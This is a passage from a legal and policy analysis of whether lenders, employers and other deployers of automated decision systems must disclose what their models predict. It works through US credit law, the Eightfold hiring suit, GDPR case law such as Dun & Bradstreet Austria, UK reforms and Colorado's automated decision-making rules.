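The FCRA mentions a target variable only in its definition of a credit score as a number that lenders use to predict "certain credit behaviors, including default". Lenders do not have to tell applicants what a score predicts. The definition may also exclude a score that predicts a lender's profit, in which case this part of the FCRA would not require the lender to disclose the score or its key factors.

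### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The two CFPB circulars explained how the ECOA applied to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, the CFPB stated that a lender could not use a model so complicated that the lender was unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding the model was no defense. The second, from September 2023, dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the sample form. In the CFPB's example, a model refuses someone because of their profession, and writing "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because it affected future earnings.

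The lender in this example gave its rationale in place of the factor. A lender that wrote "low expected profit" and left out the facts behind that estimate would make a similar mistake, so anyone drafting a disclosure of objectives should require the objective in addition to the reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. They were general statements of policy that imposed no duties of their own, so the ECOA and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons whatever technology a lender uses. But lenders and courts have lost the clearest official examples of how those requirements apply to machine learning. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, although the commentary, which the CFPB did not withdraw, requires reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

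A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB issued a rule ending disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms that the rule did not change the section on adverse action notices. Before the rule took effect on July 21, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. If a neutral policy disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need that no less harmful policy could reasonably meet.

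A disclosed objective would have been valuable evidence in such a case. The UK lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied wanted long-run profit but judged its staff on short-run default, and immigrants lost out as a result. If a US lender did the same, rejected applicants who knew both the goal and the target could argue that choosing borrowers for long-run profit would serve the lender's business need better and treat immigrants more fairly. Under the new rule, that argument is not enough, because a lender that merely picked a convenient target did not intend to discriminate. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a neutral criterion now breaks Regulation B only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or harm people on that basis.

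NCLC and Cooley note that people can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. For now, though, applicants for credit cards or car loans can make less legal use of a lender's objective than they could a year ago, and how much less depends on their state.

### Job applicants and the Eightfold suit

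The ECOA covers only creditors, so it does not require an employer to give a rejected job applicant reasons. The FCRA's notice requirements are broader and, as the CFPB points out, apply to "any person" who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. Some lawyers have therefore tried to use the FCRA against hiring software. The law professor Pauline Kim told Fortune (2026) that the current suit is not the first attempt.

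In January 2026 two job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that ranks candidates for employers. One of them, Erin Kistler, applied for jobs at PayPal, which uses the software, and did not get an interview. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers information about candidates from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, combines it with their applications and gives each candidate a score from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Act. If they are right, employers must tell applicants in a separate document that they plan to obtain a report, and must get their permission. Employers must also give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

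The complaint also contains evidence about the system's target variable. Eightfold says the score ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", which most people would take to mean success in the job. But Eightfold's marketing, which Kistler and Bhaumik quote, describes training data that record which candidates got interviews, offers or hires. If the model learned to predict those outcomes, it estimates how likely employers are to choose someone, not how well that person would do the work. A good candidate of a kind that employers have tended to overlook could then get a low score that accurately predicts what employers would do.

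The plaintiffs could win without securing a right to know what the score predicts. The FCRA would let applicants see and dispute the information about them, but it does not require anyone to disclose the score's target. The duty to list a credit score's key factors probably would not apply, because the statute defines a credit score as something lenders use. The employer would have to notify applicants that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. An applicant who wanted to know the target would still need to search the developer's publications, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did.

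Eightfold argues that the FCRA does not cover software that analyzes information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that in a later brief the company denied compiling dossiers from outside sources and called the FCRA a lasting solution "just to a different problem". TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question, not courts applying decades-old laws.

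In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that the FCRA could cover algorithmic scores of workers, which would have given the plaintiffs some official support, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The statute has not changed, and Epstein Becker Green expects the case to depend on how the court reads it, including whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and whether its scores are consumer reports (*Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). The case has moved from state to federal court (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). On August 4, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its account around September.

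### Three ways to require the objective

A court could decide that the ECOA's "specific reasons" already include the objective. In the ordinary sense of the word, the cutoff is part of the reason the loan-only lender refused the applicant at 12%. Congress also hoped that the notices would have "a beneficial competitive effect on the credit marketplace", and applicants who know the goal of the lender that refused them can more easily look for one with a different goal. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the CFPB's narrower view would not settle the matter.

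Even so, the argument would probably fail. The CFPB addressed the point almost directly when it told lenders that they need not explain how or why a factor counted. The same sentence appears in Appendix C of Regulation B, which contains the sample forms, and was still in CustomsMobile's copy in August 2026. A lender that uses those forms properly satisfies the rule, and none of the forms has a line for the objective. The ECOA also protects lenders that rely in good faith on the CFPB's official interpretations, so a court that disagreed with the CFPB could hardly penalize a lender for following it.

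The current wording covers an objective that the lender scores as a factor. If a lender gave each applicant points for expected future business, and a low score on that factor was a principal reason for refusing someone, the lender would have to list that reason. The applicant would then learn something about the lender's goal of winning repeat business. But a lender that built the same goal into its cutoff would have no such reason to list.

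Amending Regulation B would be more reliable. The CFPB could require each notice to name the outcome the lender's model predicts, and could also require the cutoff and the main considerations behind it. It would have to change the "how or why" sentence in both places and issue new sample forms. The outcome is the easiest part to add because the same short phrase would work for every applicant the model scores. Opponents would reply that an objective is not a "reason" under the ECOA. They could quote the CFPB, which defended the April 2026 rule by calling the need to align Regulation B with the statute's language "paramount".

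The April rule also shows how easily the CFPB could repeal such an amendment. The disparate-impact test had been in Regulation B since 1977. NCLC recounts that the CFPB proposed removing it in November 2025, received more than 60,000 comments during a 32-day comment period, and issued the rule substantially unchanged just over five months after proposing it. A new disclosure requirement would have a much shorter history. It would also apply only to credit, so it would not help Kistler.

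Congress could avoid the dispute over what counts as a reason by passing a statute that explicitly requires disclosure of the objective. The statute could apply to employers, insurers and public agencies as well as lenders, and could cover the price increases and changes to whole classes of accounts that the ECOA leaves out. It could also require developers to give deployers a definition of the target variable, since an employer that buys its software may not have one to disclose.

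States can write their own disclosure rules for automated decisions, as Colorado and California have done, but they have less freedom where credit reports are involved. The FCRA prevents states from adding requirements on subjects that its adverse action provisions regulate, so a lender could challenge a state law that set the contents of adverse action notices.

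## What the GDPR requires and whether it reaches the objective

The GDPR has applied across the European Union since 2018 and covers more decisions than US credit law. It governs almost any organization that uses personal data, so rejected job applicants and benefit claimants can rely on it as well as borrowers. An organization that decides why and how to use the data is called a "controller". This is usually the deployer, though a credit agency is the controller of the scores it calculates. A controller must state the purposes for which it uses people's data and, for some automated decisions, explain the logic involved. Either duty might require it to disclose the system's objective.

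### What Articles 13 to 15 and 22 require

Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people on its own initiative. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people ask for much the same information later. All three require the controller to state its purposes, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

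The duty to explain the logic is narrower. At least for decisions covered by Article 22, a controller must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention.

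Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

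The word "solely" leaves out many people. Selbst and Barocas imagine a credit union that sends applicants with a 40% to 60% chance of default to a loan officer. An applicant the software refuses at 70% can ask for the logic, but one the officer refuses at 50% probably can't, provided the officer really considers the case, even though the same model and goal are behind both refusals.

### "Credit assessment" as a stated purpose

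A stated purpose usually does not tell people what the deployer wants. If it did, the duty to state purposes would be the more useful of the two duties, because it covers all these applicants. Suppose both lenders in the earlier example give their purpose as "credit assessment". Both are telling the truth, but the applicant at 12% still cannot tell which of them counts future business, because the phrase names an activity and leaves out the target variable, the cutoff and the goal.

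A regulator could ask for more detail. In *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, the EU's data protection authorities advised that phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague. But they were mainly concerned with organizations that collect data for one purpose and use it for another. "Credit assessment" probably complies, because it is specific enough to show applicants that the lender should not use their bank statements to target advertisements at them.

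The duty to state a purpose applies more clearly when the system's target is different in kind from the stated purpose. Velogica, the life insurance tool, predicts mortality or policy lapse. If an insurer told applicants it used their data to assess their health risk but used it to predict lapse, it would be using the data for an unstated purpose. By contrast, a lender that moves its cutoff from 9.1% to 18.9% to win repeat business is still assessing credit, though a regulator might argue that winning repeat business had become a second purpose.

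A less familiar provision of Article 13 comes closest to requiring disclosure of the deployer's goal. A controller needs a legal ground for using personal data. If that ground is its own "legitimate interests", it must tell people what those interests are. In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller cannot rely on an interest that it failed to mention when it collected the data. A lender might therefore have to write "our interest in keeping profitable customers". But it can often choose another ground, such as necessity for a contract, or try to state an interest as broad as "managing credit risk".

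### The dispute over a right to explanation

If the purpose is unlikely to reveal the goal, the applicant has to depend on the information about the system's logic, and scholars disagreed for years about how much that included. Goodman and Flaxman (2017) wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the text mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. On their reading, controllers had to explain in general how the system worked, but not why it had refused a particular person. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights.

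The Court of Justice first dealt with who has to explain a decision. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

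The judges disagreed. They ruled that an agency that automatically calculates someone's probability of meeting payment commitments is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that probability, according to Richard de la Tour's (2024) summary in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. (Richard de la Tour is an advocate general, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules.) Under the opposite ruling, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank would not know enough to give one.

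This partly solves the problem of disclosing objectives, because the duty now falls on the agency, which knows what its score predicts and can disclose that target variable. But the agency may not know the score below which the bank refuses people, or why the bank chose that level. An applicant has to ask the bank for that information, and the bank must explain its logic only if its own decision was also solely automated.

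### The €10 phone contract

In the leading case on what the explanation must contain, a mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman the courts call CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score.

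That ruling was final, and CK applied to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it. The city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since losing the case. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court noticed that the explanation contradicted the refusal. According to the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had relied on a profile in which she was rated unable to pay €10 a month. The court suspected that the explanation was false and saw that CK had no way to check it.

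The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. The court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15 required all of this.

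In February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The ruling largely ended the scholarly dispute. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

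CK did not get everything the expert had recommended. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because most people could not follow either. They also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the actual profile, including why the result differed from the one it had given CK. The ruling separately sets out what happens when a controller claims that the information is a trade secret.

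The words "actually applied" mean that a controller cannot comply by describing how its system is supposed to work or how an earlier version worked. The same standard would suit a rule on objectives. Without it, a company could disclose the goal in its project proposal even after its staff had moved on to predicting something else, as CarCorp's staff did.

CK's experience also supports Edwards and Veale's complaint that such rights leave the work to the person affected. In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, she won before the regulator and in court, then had to sue again to enforce the ruling.

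### Whether the logic includes the objective

The Court of Justice did not decide whether a controller must disclose its objective, because the Vienna court did not ask about it. The Vienna court's questions covered the input data, the parameters, their influence on the rating and where they came from, but not what the rating predicted. The expert's list also omits this. In recounting the earlier proceedings, the Court of Justice describes the score as a prognosis of the probability of CK's "future behaviour", which could mean missing one payment, defaulting on a large debt or several other things.

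Three paragraphs of the judgment could support the argument that the logic includes the objective. In paragraph 43, the judges interpret Article 15 as covering "all relevant information concerning the procedure and principles" by which a system uses personal data. In paragraph 58, they turn this into a right to an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and an objective is arguably the most important principle in a system. In paragraph 60, they adopt regulators' guidance that the controller should find simple ways to explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. The lender's rationale for refusing the applicant at 12% is that it expects to lose money on the loan.

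The purpose of the right supports this reading. The judges reasoned that people need an explanation so they can contest a decision, and CK would have had trouble contesting the score without knowing what it predicted. If the score predicted whether she would pay a monthly phone bill, she could have produced a record of paid bills. That record would have mattered much less if the score predicted default on large loans.

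The next two paragraphs of the judgment give the first reason to doubt that the GDPR requires disclosure of the objective. In paragraph 61 the judges require an explanation that lets the person understand "which of his or her personal data have been used". In paragraph 62 they add that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A controller could do both without disclosing the objective.

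The supporting phrases are also weaker than they look. The guidance refers to the rationale *or* the criteria, so a controller can choose the criteria. "Principles" is the judges' translation of *zasady*, a word in the Polish version of the GDPR that can also mean "rules". The controller applies these principles to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile", so the result is the score, and a lender applies its plans for profit after the score exists. Richard de la Tour reads the provision similarly. In his opinion, the controller should describe its method, the criteria it considered and how it weighted them.

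The argument is strongest for the target variable. A company can hardly explain intelligibly how it calculated a probability without saying what it is the probability of, and the Court in *SCHUFA* defined the score by what it predicted. A short phrase such as "the chance that you will miss three payments within a year" would also meet the requirement to be concise. There is a reasonable argument for the cutoff too, since comparing the score with it is part of the procedure that produces a refusal. The right probably doesn't cover the cost weights behind the cutoff or the deployer's goal behind those weights. A court could stretch "principles" to include them, but a drafter who wants people to learn the goal should explicitly require its disclosure.

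When a language model screens job applications, the employer's instructions to the model look very much like "principles actually applied". They state the criteria, sometimes with weights, in words an applicant can read. A rejected applicant may therefore have a better claim to an account of those instructions than to anything about the model's training. As with lenders, it is doubtful that the applicant could also find out what the employer hoped to gain.

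### Counterfactual explanations

In paragraph 62, the judges suggested a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. It describes a small change in the person's data that would have produced a different decision, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". The controller can find such a change by altering the inputs and running the model again, so it doesn't have to disclose or even fully understand how the model works.

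A counterfactual explanation contains more information about the objective than a US notice does, although it never mentions one. Consider the applicant at 25%, whom both lenders refuse and to whom both could send the same list of principal reasons. Suppose that in this model every $1,000 of debt adds one percentage point to the chance of default:

| | Loan-only goal | Repeat-business goal |
|---|---|---|
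| Approve if chance of default is below | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| Reduction the applicant needs | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Explanation | "Approved if your debts were $15,900 lower" | "Approved if your debts were $6,100 lower" |

The explanations differ because the cutoffs differ. Someone who applied to both lenders would see that one was much stricter and would know which to try again after paying off $7,000, but would not know why the lenders set different cutoffs.

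A counterfactual also shows the direction in which a factor counted, which US lenders can leave out. Instead of "age of automobile", the applicant would read "approved if your car were three years newer". Sometimes the direction reveals what the model predicts. If a lender's model predicted profit, the lender might have to tell an applicant that they would have received the loan if they had repaid their last one more slowly. Most people would guess from this that the lender was not trying to predict default.

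But there are usually many changes that would reverse a decision, and the controller chooses which to report. A lender that wanted to avoid questions could mention the applicant's debts and leave out the early repayment. The ruling's only safeguard against this is the general requirement that the information be relevant. A rule could require the controller to report, for each of several factors, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, including any factor that counts in a direction most applicants would not expect.

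### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had tested the same rights in Amsterdam two years before the Court of Justice ruled on CK's contract. Most had worked in Britain and some in Portugal, and a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them. Some wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and others how the companies allocated rides and set pay.

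The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in April 2023. Uber argued that its staff reviewed the fraud cases, but the court found this review little more than symbolic in the deactivations at issue, so those decisions were solely automated. The court also treated ride allocation and fare setting as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles". The companies had to explain the main factors in their decisions and the role each played, but did not have to hand over their algorithms.

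The rulings make it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", so more people can ask for the logic behind a decision. They do less to get the system's objective disclosed. A driver who learns that their earnings profile affected which rides they were offered still doesn't know the company's goal, because the company could use the same profile to reward its highest earners, spread work evenly, or give occasional drivers just enough rides to keep them from leaving.

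In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber still had not properly explained why it had deactivated two drivers' accounts, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers had union support and a court order backed by daily fines, which few people who are denied a phone contract or a loan will have.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would change these rights by rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, so that a lender could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

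The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft from June, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but keeps the clarification about contracts.

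At present, a cautious lender may keep a loan officer involved partly to stay outside Article 22, which leaves its applicants with no clear right to an explanation of the system's logic. If the clarification made full automation legally safer, the lender might remove the officer. Applicants would then gain that right but lose the human reviewer, which seems worse for anyone the officer would have approved.

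The changes to access requests may matter more. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. Those might include a driver's request for evidence to support an employment claim, or a loan applicant's request to know a lender's target. The June draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. It would also treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, so an applicant would be wise to ask specifically what the score predicts. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026, netzpolitik.org) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

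A proposed exception to Article 13 would affect the disclosure of objectives less. Controllers would not have to state their purposes when the person can be expected to know them already, but the June draft limits this exception to simple relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a customer, and excludes employment.

None of this was law at the end of 2026. Member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl's article gave February 2027 as the expected date, but in early December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in a news item, *Digital Omnibus*,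 that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was split. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 and the Court's rulings apply as they stand.

### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now loosened its limits on automated decisions further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organizations can generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects as long as they provide safeguards. These include giving people information about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

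The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision with the kind of review that the Amsterdam judges dismissed as symbolic would probably count as solely automated. People also still have the right to meaningful information about the logic. But UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account without having to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after the UK had left the EU. A British applicant who asks a credit agency for the "principles actually applied" therefore has a weaker claim than an Austrian one.

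The UK has an easier way to require disclosure of the objective. Under Article 22D, ministers can add to the required safeguards by regulation, so they could oblige an organization to state what a system predicts, or what the organization wants from it, without another Act of Parliament.

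## Newer laws that ask for a system's purpose or objective

British ministers would go further than most governments that have already legislated if they required organizations to state what their systems predict. Colorado, California, the EU, Italy, France and China have adopted or drafted rules that entitle someone to learn a system's purpose, aim or objective. But "purpose" is even vaguer than "objective". A landlord required to state the purpose of its tenant-screening software could answer "to screen tenants", which, like a lender's "credit assessment", names only the system's task.

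### Colorado's new act

In 2024 Colorado passed what Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, calls the nation's first comprehensive state AI law. It would have required deployers to tell people the purpose of a high-risk system before using it to make an important decision about them. The law never took effect, and on May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act doesn't require the statement of purpose. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things legislators left out.

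Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A deployer has duties when a system's output "materially influences" one of these decisions, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. Under the GDPR, a deployer can often avoid explaining a system's logic by having an employee make the final decision, but that will be harder in Colorado. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that under the attorney general's rules, the state presumes that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer then has to produce evidence that the score didn't influence the decision.

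Before using a system, the deployer must clearly notify people that it uses one and tell them how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and "the role the covered ADMT played" in it. It must also explain their rights to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision, as well as how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used.

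None of this requires the deployer to disclose what the system predicts. A landlord could write, "We refused your application. A screening tool gave you a score, which our staff considered along with your references." This describes the decision and the system's role in it, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the score predicted late rent, property damage or a short stay.

The name and version number may be more useful than the description. Patients who read about the biased health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could not tell whether their own hospital used it. Someone in Colorado who was turned down by three landlords could find out that all three used the same version of the same product. A journalist could collect replies like these and ask the developer what that version predicts. The version matters because a system's objective can change, as it did at CarCorp.

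People who receive a poor notice cannot sue over it, since only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the attorney general's office had promised companies only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A vague description of a system's role would probably not qualify as an egregious and intentional violation.

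### "Specific purpose" in Colorado's draft rules

The act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules on August 11, 2026 that restored the word "purpose". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require a notice after an adverse outcome to describe "the specific purpose for which the Deployer used the Covered ADMT". The employment law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the draft went "well beyond the statute".

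Two examples illustrate the requirement. In the first, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated system produced a score, which counted equally with the interviewers' scores. In the second, the landlord of an apartment building tells a tenant that it uses a score "for setting security deposits" and that an employee reviews it. The candidate learns the score's weight, which is part of the decision rule, but neither person learns what the score measures. If these examples show what complies, a company only has to name the task the score is used for.

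Other parts of the draft come closer to requiring disclosure of the target variable. When a score is one of the principal reasons for a decision, the deployer would have to disclose the person's score and the personal data behind it. The requirement does not mention what the score predicts, but in its example, a tenant who has to pay a double deposit learns that they received 82 out of 100 on "a risk score predicting future likelihood of property damage". The draft would also require deployers to "explain and identify" any inferences that were principal reasons, and some of its examples of inferences are predictions.

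The most revealing of these concerns a home insurance claim. The insurer's notice gives its reasons as the customer's earlier claims and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims based on your geographic location". Most people would assume that an insurer reviewing a claim was working out whether the damage was real and the policy covered it. From this notice, they would learn that the insurer was also estimating how expensive they would be as a customer, and they could object to that. (The draft warns that its examples are not necessarily lawful ways to make decisions.)

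In the draft's example about promotion, a software developer learns only that she was unsuccessful because of her performance evaluations and a coding test. She doesn't learn whether the system was predicting how well she would manage people or how long she would stay. The insurance customer's notice reveals what the system was predicting because it lists the prediction itself as a reason, whereas hers lists only the facts behind the prediction. Many deployers could probably choose which kind of reason to list.

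Under the draft, applicants would learn the cutoff in a few cases. If a piece of personal data led to an automatic refusal, the deployer would have to disclose it. In one example, an organization that helps people with home-buying costs tells an applicant that their income is above its $75,000 limit. In another, the applicant learns that their credit score of 580 was an automatic denial factor, but not what score they needed. The requirement probably wouldn't cover the loan-only lender's 9.1%, because it applies to data "used in" the system, and the system produces the applicant's 12%.

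Crenshaw instead asked the office to confirm that tools applying preset "if-then" cutoffs are not covered ADMT. If the office did so, a deployer might treat its model and its cutoff as separate tools and describe only the model. In the lending example, however, the lender's goal takes effect through the cutoff.

The draft's largest gap concerns borrowers. A lender that sends an adverse action notice under the ECOA or the FCRA would only have to add the instructions for requesting information and the explanation of rights, not the specific purpose, which is in a different part of the rule. A bank that refused someone a loan and sent that notice would therefore not have to state its specific purpose, although it would have to if it sent the same person's credit card debt to collections without a federal notice. The statute itself seems stricter, because it accepts a federal notice only if that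 notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements.

This exception could also produce an odd result in hiring. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses information from a consumer reporting agency to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Because it sends the other 77 an FCRA notice, it does not have to describe the system's purpose to them or give the principal reasons. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold want a court to treat its scores as consumer reports. If they win, employers in Colorado that use such scores would have to send FCRA notices, but under a rule like this one they could leave out the system's purpose.

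The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. According to Crenshaw, the October version still required deployers to name their data sources. It also treated a system's final score, ranking or prediction as personal data that people could request, which the Chamber opposed. The target variable would matter more if people could see the output, because they can't interpret a score of 82 without knowing what it measures.

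Some commenters wanted more disclosure. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for notices that distinguish the factors that generated an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. This is close to the difference between a model's estimate and a decision rule. In Thornhill's example, summarized in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, an applicant learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience and that the employer required twelve. The applicant can then dispute the record or the requirement. A notice that gave only a typical data category, such as "employment information", would not have helped the applicant dispute either one.

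Staney reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. The office renumbered and revised the rules between August and adoption, so anyone relying on the words "specific purpose" should check them against the adopted version.

### What a developer must tell a deployer

A deployer cannot disclose a target variable it doesn't know. An employer that buys a ranking tool may know only that higher scores are better. Colorado's act addresses this by requiring developers to give each deployer a set of documents covering:

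- the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to make its own disclosures.

The list does not include the target variable. A developer that trained its tool on records of which candidates employers had interviewed and hired, as the complaint against Eightfold alleges it did, could give the intended use as "ranking applicants for interview". Its description of the training data would be more helpful, because an employer that read "past applications and hiring outcomes" might infer that the tool predicts employers' choices and not performance in the job. But the act does not require the employer to pass that description on to applicants.

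The last item on the list could fill the gap, but it depends on what the deployer must disclose in its notice. If "specific purpose" means only the task, the employer already knows it and needs nothing from the developer. If it also includes what the score predicts, the developer must supply that information.

The August draft used this link effectively to get reasons to deployers. A deployer would break the rule if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. The CFPB had said much the same of lenders in a circular it later withdrew. A developer that wanted customers in Colorado would therefore have had to give them a way to generate those reasons, and the draft required developers to provide, as appropriate, instructions for finding the "reasoning and primary factors" behind an output. A drafter could get developers to disclose the target variable to deployers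 in the same way, by adding that a deployer does not comply if it cannot state what the output predicts.

Developers must also notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of changes likely to affect a system's outputs or intended use. This presumably includes retraining a model on a new target. If a developer made a change like Allegheny County's decision to stop predicting further reports, the deployer would need to know before sending its next letter.

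Often more than two companies are involved. A software firm might build a hiring product on another company's language model and sell it to employers. The draft calls the software firm a "midstream developer" and would require it to obtain the model company's documents, as far as it reasonably can, and pass them on. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, a statement of the draft's aims, says that documents and information should "flow between parties". But the model company's documents would contain little about hiring. The software firm probably wrote the instructions about hiring, and the draft does not specifically require it to hand them over.

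If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot's developer may not have to give the employer any documents, because the duty applies only when the developer marketed, configured or licensed the system for such decisions. The missing documents matter less here than they would with a scoring model, because the employer wrote the chatbot's instructions and so already has the part of the objective that concerns the job.

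### California's regulations

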